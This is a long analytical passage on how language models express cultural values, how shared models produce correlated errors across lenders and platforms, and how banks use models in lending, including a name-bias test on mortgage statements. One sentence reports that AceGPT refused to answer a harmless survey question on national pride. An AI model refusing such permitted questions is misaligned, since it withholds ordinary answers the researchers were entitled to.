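Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, looked for a link with training text. They gave five American and five Chinese models a different questionnaire, with 24 questions, and asked them to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models tended to give middling answers for every country, so they matched India well without adapting to it, because India's real scores are also middling. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country. A high ratio means that the error was small relative to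 how far the country is from the average. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany, 0.87 for China and 0.59 for Bangladesh.

These ratios rose with the share of web content in a country's main language and with the size of its economy. However, the United States is far above the other countries on both the ratio and web content, and one extreme point can produce a strong correlation by itself.

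The Chinese models complicate the explanation because they also matched the United States better than China, even when the questions were in Chinese. Their developers may have used much of the same English text as American companies, but Sukiennik and colleagues could not check this. Nguyen and Ahmad likewise found three Chinese Qwen models on the self-expression side of the map, though they asked the questions only in English. They could not place AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, because it refused to answer the question on national pride.

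The amount of text available from a country cannot fully explain how accurately models place it. When Daryani and colleagues asked four 2026 models about named countries, Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five the models placed least accurately. Most of these four have plenty of text online in their own languages.

The evidence on human raters is thinner. GPT-3.5-turbo was the first of the five OpenAI models to be trained with a reward model built from human preferences, and it gave much more secular answers than GPT-3. Tao and colleagues suspect that the raters' own values contributed to the shift. But GPT-3's answers already leaned toward self-expression, so this kind of training cannot have created that lean. To separate the effects, a developer would have to train copies of one base model on ratings from different countries and compare them.

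### Results from 2026

Newer models still show this lean. Daryani and colleagues compared GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash with surveys from 40 countries. They asked each model how a whole population would divide over the possible answers, which is fairer to compare with a national average. They also weighted the survey items equally, so their map has a different scale and its distances are not comparable with Tao's.

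When the question named no country, the four models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from the real countries. The average country is only 0.40 from the centre of this map, so a model that always gave the world average would have been closer than any of the four.

Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24, so the models contain more information about national differences than their default answers suggest. Even then, all except Gemini placed countries 0.04 to 0.12 too far towards self-expression. Their answers were also somewhat out of date. On average, they best fitted a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one.

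A company is more likely to prompt its model with an occupation than with a nationality. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models with downloadable weights answer the ten questions as people in 234 occupations. The answers were more secular for accountants and auditors, further towards self-expression for designers and counsellors, and more traditional for people in religious work. Most stayed in or near the Western part of the map. Telling the marketplace's model to act as an experienced loan officer may shift its expressed values a little, but probably won't make them match those of Nigerians.

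### An audit of personal advice

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that chatbots give, because people rarely ask a chatbot to rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10 and are more likely to ask whether they should leave their husband. The audit used ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage without affection, a husband who wants his wife to stop working, an eldest child with a job offer abroad, and a manager whose plan will fail.

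Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered all ten dilemmas as if for users in ten countries. The United States version was in English. Each of the other nine countries had three versions: one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. With 28 versions of each dilemma, the three models gave 840 answers in total.

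Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (advice that puts family and community first) to 5 (advice that puts the individual first). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted a country benchmark taken from the World Values Survey and converted to the same scale.

The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, while the advice for Japan was less individualist than the benchmark by 0.43 points. By topic, the gap was largest for the wife's career, also at 1.85, and nearly as large for the arranged marriage. The models were 0.26 points more deferential than the benchmark about challenging a manager.

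The local language had little effect once the user had named a country. It made Claude's advice about 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. With three models tested, differences that small could be due to chance.

The benchmark is the weakest part of the audit. Jeripity Venkata uses survey question Q45 to measure attitudes to divorce, Q71 for deference to authority and Q75 for gender roles. The International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry, *World Values Survey* (2024), lists Q45 as "Greater respect for authority", Q71 as confidence in the government and Q75 as confidence in universities. These three questions supply the benchmark for six of the ten dilemmas. The +1.85 for the wife's career therefore comes from comparing advice about marriage with confidence in universities.

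The conversion to a five-point scale is also doubtful. According to the audit, benchmarks of 1.00 and 5.00 are the ends of a question's answer scale. A national average can reach an end of the scale only if every respondent gives that answer, yet Japan's benchmark is 5.00 on two of the five questions. One of India's benchmarks is 2.08 in the text but 1.00 in the table.

Comparing the advice scores with the benchmarks shows how much this matters. The averages below are calculated from the audit's tables.

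| Country | Advice score | Survey benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Nigerian and Japanese users got advice that scored almost the same. About nine-tenths of the contrast between Nigeria's gap of +1.85 and Japan's of −0.43 comes from the benchmarks, which also rate Japan as more individualist than the United States. Jeripity Venkata reads the Japanese result as a sign that the models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan. They may well hold one, but this comparison can't establish that. The abstract also lists India's gap as the second largest, although Russia's and China's are larger.

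A further problem is that a third of the Nigerian answers came from prompts that did not indicate the user was Nigerian. English counted as Nigeria's local language, so the prompts without a country sentence were identical to those for the United States. Leaving those answers out lowers Nigeria's gap only slightly, to about +1.7.

The scoring has limits too. The two judges agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.575, and both may share the lean of the models they scored. No native speakers checked the scores, and Google Translate produced the translations. The judges also knew each user's country, but this may not have mattered much, since they gave answers to the identical American and Nigerian prompts nearly the same average scores, 4.23 and 4.17.

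The audit also used only ten dilemmas, and most of them already state what the person wants. In one, the wife says "I do not want to give up my career." An adviser who takes her side may be responding to her wishes rather than to a Western idea of marriage. To settle that, the audit would have needed advice on the same dilemmas from respected people in Lagos or Delhi.

The advice scores are still informative because they do not depend on the survey. In nine of the ten countries the average was well above the midpoint of 3, and only the advice to Indian users was balanced. Answers in English to users who named their country averaged 3.71, about half a point below the American average of 4.23. The models adapted their advice to the user's country, but in most cases it still favoured the individual.

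### Less variety than real populations

A model can match a country's average answer and still misrepresent its people. If half of a population answers 1 on a ten-point question and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5. A simulated population that divides evenly between 5 and 6 has the same average, although nobody in it holds either of the real population's views.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, measured this difference by dividing the variance of the answers to each question by the largest variance its scale allows. On a ten-point scale the maximum is 20.25, which is the variance of the half-and-half population above. Answers split evenly between 5 and 6 have a variance of only 0.25, so the simulated and real populations in the example differ greatly on this measure.

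The models tested, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and several Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models, gave much less varied answers than real respondents did, even when the prompt named the country or described an individual respondent. Making a model's choices more random adds variety but also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale, which the researchers had to correct for separately.

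When one model makes all the decisions, they vary less, and this matters for a company even where the model's answers are right on average. People within a country disagree about many such cases, which a national average doesn't show. Twenty clerks in Osaka might disagree about the rice cooker, and a customer refused by one could try another, whereas one model with one set of instructions will tend to give the same answer every time.

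### When the question format changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that these tests measure a property of the model. They gave 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed two details that should not affect the answer. These were the order of the options, from "Very important" to "Not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text.

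With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data was 0.114. The format changes often moved a model's answers by more than this. With four options, neighbouring answers are a third of the scale apart, so a shift of 0.114 means that about one answer in three moved by one option in the same direction. A researcher who listed the options in reverse might therefore report that the same model resembles a different country.

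Khan and colleagues then tried a task closer to a real decision. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of cover letters for technology jobs in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist. They made 100 pairs of letters for each of six cultural dimensions and asked the models to choose between the letters in each pair.

The model's preferences again depended on how the question was asked. Requiring the model to give reasons before its rating moved the average preference between long-term and short-term letters by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also had large effects on some dimensions. Other changes had much smaller effects, and using a four-, five- or six-point scale never had an effect above 0.09. Preferences about hierarchy hardly changed under any of the variations.

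This experiment is less damaging than the one with reordered options, because a career coach and a hiring manager could reasonably want different things from a letter, and a model that has to give reasons may read more carefully. GPT-4o's rewriting could also have made some letters worse, so a preference for the long-term version might be a preference for the better letter. Still, a company that adds "explain your reasoning" to its instructions should expect some decisions to change.

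Their third experiment tested whether a model that matches a country on a few dimensions will match it on others. They had models answer a 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions. They repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions and compared the results. With only one or two dimensions, the groups were hardly more similar than expected by chance.

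However, a few dimensions also summarize the human data poorly, so this result is reason for caution about the surveys as much as the models. The study divided the 65 countries among the five models, so some differences between countries may be differences between models. Either way, a company cannot assume that a model that shares Japanese views on religion also shares Japanese views on lateness.

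Khan and colleagues' last example concerns a widely noticed claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, with and without a neutral option. It chose "No preference" in every comparison when that option was available, but its choices produced a ranking of countries when it was not.

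Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking came from the test and not from a settled preference. That is a fair reading, but many business systems also force a choice. A model that has to approve or refuse a loan, for example, cannot answer "no preference". A tendency that appears only under a forced choice can therefore still affect applicants, though the company may be able to avoid it by letting the model refer cases to an employee.

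Khan and colleagues also found that models often failed to give humanlike answers when told to respond as people from a given country. They accept that stable preferences may exist in narrower settings, and they do not claim that all such tests are worthless.

### Which findings hold up

One response to this criticism is to ask each question in many ways and average the answers. Tao and colleagues used ten descriptions of the respondent, but they kept the order of the options and the reply format fixed, so their averages would not remove the effects that Khan and colleagues found. Daryani and colleagues instead asked ten times for a distribution of answers. They cite work by Liu and colleagues in which the distributions before and after a change of wording had a correlation above 0.96. This suggests that the pattern of answers is stable, though a correlation would not reveal a change that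 moved every answer by the same amount.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the problem directly. They asked 12 models the ten map questions with 30 different prompts, in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and also repeated one prompt ten times. For each model $m$ and question $q$ they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

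The ratio is calculated by adding the variation from repeating a prompt to the variation from rewording it, then dividing the sum by the spread between different models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the measure of instability exceeded the limit of 1. Larger models were not always more stable. GPT-4o exceeded the limit on six of the ten questions, and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B 2.4 units on the map, more than the distance between GPT-4o and Uruguay.

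These results rule out any confident claim that one model's values are Finnish and another's Dutch, or that one supplier's model is slightly less Western than another's. They weaken the general finding much less, because the ratio compares models with each other, not with countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, the spread between them would be tiny and the ratio high, even though all their answers would be far from Jordan's.

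Nguyen and Ahmad saw the lean again in the same experiment. Under neutral prompts, all ten models they could place were on the self-expression side of the map. The friendly and combative tones moved the models further in that direction on average. GPT-4o was 4.1 units from Jordan, so even a shift of 2.4 units would not be enough to reach it.

The lean towards self-expression is probably real, because it appears in models from several companies and countries, from 2020 to 2026, and under different ways of asking. The evidence for a lean towards either traditional or secular values is much weaker. Daryani and colleagues tested four models on named countries. Three placed the countries slightly too far towards tradition, and Qwen placed them too far towards secular values.

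Another reply is to give the model situations instead of asking about its values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns each survey item behind the map into a set of scenarios, uses the probability of the model's choice as the answer, and calculates a position on the map from that. Such tests seem steadier. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found that rewording the prompt changed models' value scores by 9.3% on a questionnaire but only 2.5% when they chose between actions. However, a steady answer to one scenario doesn't establish how the model would answer others, and the advice audit shows how hard it is to find a fair human benchmark for a scenario.

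### Whether stated values predict decisions

Huang and colleagues also compared models' answers to a questionnaire about values with the actions the models chose in specific situations. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote possible actions that expressed ten basic values, such as security, tradition, achievement and self-direction. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Ten American and Chinese models answered these questions and a standard 40-item questionnaire about the same ten values.

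The average correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and how often it chose each value was only 0.32, so the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in its choices. People were not much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.41 for 47 Americans who completed both parts.

The ten models did agree with each other on which actions to choose. The correlation was 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, regardless of the developer's country, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the variation among people is probably noise, because each person answered about 107 questions and most of the models answered all 15,000. But if some of it is real, switching from an American supplier to a Chinese one may change a company's decisions less than the questionnaire results suggest.

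The models' choices correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the participants' average choices. The posts were from an English-language site, and the participants were all born in the United States. It is unknown whether the models' choices would match those of people in Osaka or Lagos.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the values that models state with the actions they choose, for 56 values in twelve countries. Most of the differences were small for GPT-4o-mini, but some of the large ones concerned the values "Independent" and "Choosing Own Goals", which are close to what the advice audit tried to measure. A company that relies on a questionnaire could therefore misjudge how far the model will side with an individual against a family.

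The marketplace's decisions resemble these tests even less. A model that gives advice can weigh the user's wishes as it likes, but the refund model has a fourteen-day limit and an instruction to allow "a fair exception". Its values can only affect how it interprets "fair". The map is of little help with that, because a company that knows a model is tolerant and in favour of signing petitions still cannot tell whether it will grant a refund to a customer in Osaka who is two days late.

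## How one system's errors spread across markets

A clerk in Osaka who is too strict about late refund requests affects only the customers that clerk serves. If the marketplace's model is too strict, it makes the same mistake with every customer in Osaka who asks late, and perhaps with those in Lagos and Casablanca. Customers may encounter the same mistake at other companies that use the model. But a single system may make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, and a company can correct it once for every country.

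### Lenders that share a model

Suppose three lenders operate in Lagos and each refuses 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they share one model, up to 10% of good applicants can't borrow from any of them, and the figure reaches 10% when the lenders also use the same files and cutoff. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference in its own figures.

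Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the observed rate of failure by all systems by the rate that independent failures would produce:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

A ratio of 0 means that nobody fails everywhere, 1 means that people fail everywhere as often as they would if failures were independent, and anything above 1 means that they do so more often. For the three Lagos lenders that share one model, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.001, or 100. The ratio alone can mislead, because three identical systems that wrongly refuse only 1% of good applicants have a ratio of 10,000 but shut out far fewer people.

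Few Lagos traders also apply for loans in Dhaka or Lima, so a company that uses one model in many countries rarely refuses the same person in more than one of them, though it may refuse the same kind of person in all of them. The researchers therefore also define a ratio for groups. Suppose the marketplace lends in three countries, and in each one a fifth of the good applicants keep informal sales records. The model wrongly refuses 30% of them and 5% of everyone else, for an average of 10%. With each group weighted by its size, the ratio is (0.2 × 0.3³ + 0.8 × 0.05³) / 0.1³, or about 5.5.

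In the 2022 experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects that depended on how the developer adapted it. Two lenders that start from one language model may therefore make somewhat different errors.

### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. They showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms take turns in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available from the same pool. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking or that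 of a shared, more accurate algorithm.

An example shows how sharing a model can go wrong. Suppose two lenders can each make one more loan, and three traders apply, one much stronger than the others. Each lender's staff rank her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The shared model ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

If two lenders use the same model, they lend to the top two traders on one list, and a particular trader gets a loan 85% of the time. If both rely on their own staff instead, the lender that chooses first picks her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other lender picks her 70% of the time: 60% because she is first on its list, and 10% because she is second and the first lender has already chosen the trader above her. Her overall chance of a loan is then 60% + 0.4 × 70%, or 88%.

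Each lender still gains by switching to the model. Switching raises a lender's chance of lending to the applicant from 44% to 50.5% if its rival relies on staff, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if its rival uses the model. Both lenders therefore switch, and the applicant is then less likely to get a loan than when both relied on staff.

This loss occurs only when the shared model is slightly better than the staff. If it ranked her first 80% of the time and second 10%, two lenders sharing it would reach her 90% of the time. The lenders must also have a limited number of loans, since otherwise one lender's choice doesn't affect the other's options. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

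### Mistakes that different models share

Using different suppliers helps applicants only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which may explain part of the overlap.

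Comparing pairs of models understates how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

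In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate to each other. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 pairs. If the models' errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. Kohli calculated that the nine models together carried as much information as about 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators.

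A company might have a second model check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both are wrong:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.5% of cases. In one of the researchers' tests, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. At the same 10% and 5% error rates, that would reduce joint errors only from 2.9% to 2.2% of cases, so using one model to check the other would still miss nearly half of the better model's mistakes. In the researchers' own data, using a different family made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim.

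Models from different companies also share some mistakes about less documented cultures. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from four companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four were wrong on 172, often by saying that a script had a religious use when it did not. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so this is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results.

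However, models that agree with each other aren't always wrong. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from ten providers choose between American job applicants. Training the models to follow instructions raised from 5.6% to 17.3% the share of applicants whom at least nine models tended to reject. Most of the increase probably came from the models agreeing on who was better qualified, which is what an employer wants. But the models shut out 20.1% of older applicants, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

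Evidence from real decisions comes from a kind of system older than language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. Positions rejected 41.8% of applicants on average, so about 3% would have received four rejections if each position had rejected applicants independently at that rate.

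The researchers contrast this with a study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where the pattern of rejections was consistent with each company deciding independently. That comparison probably exaggerates the vendor's effect. The invented applicants were meant to be about equally appealing, but real applicants are not, so separate recruiters would also have rejected some of the same people everywhere.

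### One cutoff where scores are less reliable

A shared cutoff can treat two markets differently even if the model has no bias against either. For an illustration, let applicants' true quality $q$, here their ability to repay, follow a standard normal distribution in both markets, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's score is $s = q + e$, where $e$ is random noise. The reliability $r$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applicants:

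$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

Suppose reliability is 0.9 in a market where applicants have full bank records and 0.5 in one where records are patchy. The best estimate of an applicant's quality is $\hat q = r s$, which moves the score towards the average, and moves it further when the score is less reliable. The variance of these estimates is $r^2 \times 1/r = r$, so their standard deviation is $\sqrt r$. The share of applicants whose estimate exceeds a cutoff $c$ is therefore

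$$P(\hat q > c) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt r}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

| Cutoff | Approved, reliability 0.9 | Approved, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 70% | 76% |

The direction flips because the estimates in the noisier market lie closer to the average. A selective lender, whose cutoff is well above the average, therefore approves fewer people in that market, while a lenient lender, whose cutoff is below the average, approves more.

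Approval rates also understate the harm to good applicants. In both markets, 15.9% of applicants have a true quality above 1. With the cutoff at 1, the system approves about 77% of these applicants in the first market but only 33% in the second. Under the lenient cutoff, the second market's extra approvals include more people who can't repay. Setting a separate cutoff for each market can even out approval rates, but it doesn't help the system tell good applicants from bad ones.

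This result assumes that the lender uses the adjusted estimate. If the lender instead compares the raw score $s$ with a cutoff of 1, the result reverses, because noise spreads raw scores out. The system then approves 17% in the first market and 24% in the second. A company that asks a language model for a score from 0 to 100 may not know whether that score is raw or adjusted, so it can't assume that noise will lower the approval rate in the smaller market.

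### Small markets in a large average

A company can miss a high error rate in small markets if it looks only at one error rate for all its markets. Suppose a system makes errors in 2% of cases in the markets that supply 95% of its work, and in 20% of cases in the rest. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. In a million cases, the small markets would account for 50,000 cases and 10,000 of the 29,000 errors.

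An update can also lower the average error rate while raising the rate in small markets. If errors fall from 2% to 1% in the large markets and rise from 20% to 35% in the small ones, the average drops to 2.7%. A manager who sees only that figure would approve the update. Meta's published average error figures for moderation have the same limitation.

In the pymetrics data, a hiring system passed a test for racial disparity overall but failed it in some positions. American guidelines call for scrutiny when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the system recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and about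 a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

### The case for a single system

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends shared systems against most objections. If 90 firms have one job each and 100 people apply, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Separate algorithms change who those ten are. More people would get jobs under separate algorithms if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but that in effect assumes there are more jobs.

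That reply works better for hiring than for some of the marketplace's decisions. A lender that can raise more money whenever it finds good customers has no fixed number of loans to make, and a platform has no quota of comments to remove, so the difference between shutting out 0.1% and 10% of good applicants is real. A lender with a fixed budget is closer to the hiring case.

Sharing a model can also benefit applicants. In simulated markets where each firm had one job, Kim and colleagues found that successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because those with offers had more to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with the time to apply everywhere. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made success about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

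A company can also examine one system much more thoroughly than it can hundreds of employees. If the marketplace discovers that its model misreads informal sales records, it can fix the fault in every country with one change, then rerun old files to find the traders who were wrongly refused. But a bad change reaches every country at once, and a company that watches only its average results across countries may not notice the fault.

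Applying one rule also has value, because a customer's refund then doesn't depend on which clerk opens the message. The people a model replaces may also be biased, and Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers underrate candidates with a non-native accent. But human bias varies between employers. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in one study of American interview decisions. An applicant rejected by a biased employer could therefore try a fairer one, but that doesn't help if both use the same model.

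Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many algorithms into one system that averages their scores. In their simulations, this system led to better hires than separate algorithms, which in turn did better than one ordinary shared algorithm. But the simulated algorithms made independent errors. With real language models the gain may be small or absent, since the majority vote of Kohli's nine models was never meaningfully more accurate than the best single model.

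A shared system may stop learning, which Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling objection to it. A lender that refuses every trader with informal records never finds out which of them would have repaid. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each taking the one with the better record so far. The population more often failed to identify the better option when everyone saw the same record than when it was split into groups with separate records. A single lender could avoid this by approving some uncertain applicants, but it would have to accept losses now to gain knowledge it can use later.

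### Loans, refunds and comments

Whether one system is the better choice depends on which of the marketplace's three decisions it makes. The Osaka customer can ask only the shop that sold the rice cooker for a refund, so it hardly matters to him whether other shops use the same model. One system is better for him if it handles late refunds more fairly, by local standards, than the clerks did, and if someone in Osaka can overrule it.

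The critics have a stronger case on comments. If several platforms use the same model, all of them may remove the football joke, and because the number of comments isn't limited, removing it doesn't make room for another. Using a shared model is defensible if its error rate in Moroccan Arabic, measured separately from other languages, is lower than that of the moderators or software it replaces. The platform would still need a way to catch the remaining errors, and a second language model may well misread the same joke.

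If the model wrongly rejects a trader in Lagos, a local lender that has watched her run her stall for years can still lend to her. But if every lender runs the same model on the same file, the good traders it misjudges can't borrow anywhere. In that case critics of a shared model are right, even if it beats loan officers on average. Its defenders are right if lenders have a fixed amount to lend and the model is clearly better than the loan officers in Lagos itself, because about as many traders then get loans as before and more of them repay.

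## Credit and lending

The harm a shared model can do to the Lagos trader depends on what lenders let it do. In the deployments that banks have described publicly, language models mostly read documents and draft assessments, and a person decides on the loan. But tests show that a name in a bank statement can change a model's summary of a file, and that the quality of the applicant's English can change its decisions. An employee who works from the summary may not notice either effect.

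### Where language models enter lending

TD Bank Group, a Canadian bank, began using an AI agent on mortgage applications in January 2026, American Banker reported in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. The agent reads identity papers, account statements and proof of income, extracts the relevant figures, checks for inconsistencies and writes a summary. This takes minutes, compared with about 15 hours for staff. A bank employee then makes the decision. TD plans to use agents for business loans next.

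DBS, a Singapore bank, uses AI agents to write the first draft of credit memos, in which staff assess borrowers. According to WealthBriefingAsia's *DBS Keeps Agentic AI Story Bubbling* (2026), about 1,500 employees around the world will use the system for large and mid-sized companies.

Banks in emerging markets are also using AI in lending. TBC Bank operates in Georgia and Uzbekistan, and its deputy chief executive told S&P Global (2025) that AI now carries out 60% to 70% of the credit paper process for corporate clients, including the analysis of the company and its finances. The bank's AI agents also handle 90% of payment reminders to customers who have recently fallen behind.

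The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. In the survey, 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI in credit risk modelling, though this figure includes older statistical methods. Firms in emerging markets reported more advanced use of AI than firms in rich countries. Sixty-three percent of firms had built internal workflows on outside companies' models, and 76% used OpenAI's, so many lenders could be exposed to the same model's mistakes.

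Some banks let AI score business borrowers. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) warns that they often do so without updating their own rules.

### How this differs from a credit score

A traditional credit score comes from a statistical formula. One common type, logistic regression, estimates the probability $p$ that an applicant will repay:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i x_i$$

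Each $x_i$ is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of late payments, and each weight $\beta_i$ comes from the records of past borrowers. The applicant's name cannot change the result unless the lender includes it among these facts. A formula can still discriminate indirectly, for example through a postcode that closely correlates with ethnicity, but an auditor can read its weights and see which facts it uses.

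A language model receives the applicant's file as text, and anything in that text can affect its output, including the names of people who have sent the applicant money. It has no short list of weights for an auditor to read. The layout of the text may matter too. *Accept or Deny?*, a 2025 study, compares ways of turning a table of loan data into text.

Lenders accept this because the model can do work that a formula can't. A TD executive told American Banker that fixed rules could not reliably work out an income from a pay stub, rental payments and blurry phone photos, which is why the bank had used people. TD has its model pass the arithmetic to a calculator or spreadsheet, which avoids arithmetic errors but doesn't help if the model has misunderstood what a payment was for.

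### MortarBench and deposits from people with foreign names

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on this kind of document reading. It tested seven models as assistants to American mortgage officers. Tidalwave, a vendor in that market, co-wrote and partly funded the study.

The researchers kept 47 of the questions that real loan officers had asked a chatbot, such as which deposits count as large. They made four cases for each question, or 188 in total. Each case has a 60-day bank statement and a standard form with the applicant's finances. The statements are synthetic, but their payments follow the patterns in 300 real ones. The researchers edited the documents so that each case had a known answer, for example by adding transactions until the statement contained exactly three "buy now, pay later" payments.

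Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 80.8 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit for lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.1. The models mainly erred by including too much. On questions that asked for a list of transactions, Gemini included at least one incorrect transaction 36.7% of the time and never left out a correct one. Newer models have replaced several of those tested and may do better.

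The researchers then tested whether names affect which deposits a model flags. They added a deposit labelled "ACH CREDIT" followed by a name, and asked the model which deposits "could be of foreign origin". ACH is an American payment network that carries mostly domestic transfers, so only the name in the entry suggested another country. They used ten common personal names in each of six languages, and also wrote the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters.

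The table shows how often the seven models flagged the deposit, with and without CRIT, a correction that Toles and colleagues developed. The CRIT averages are calculated from their results for each model.

| Sender's name | Standard instructions | With CRIT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15.7% | 0% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% | 0% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% | 3.3% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in the original script | 92.4% | 55.2% |

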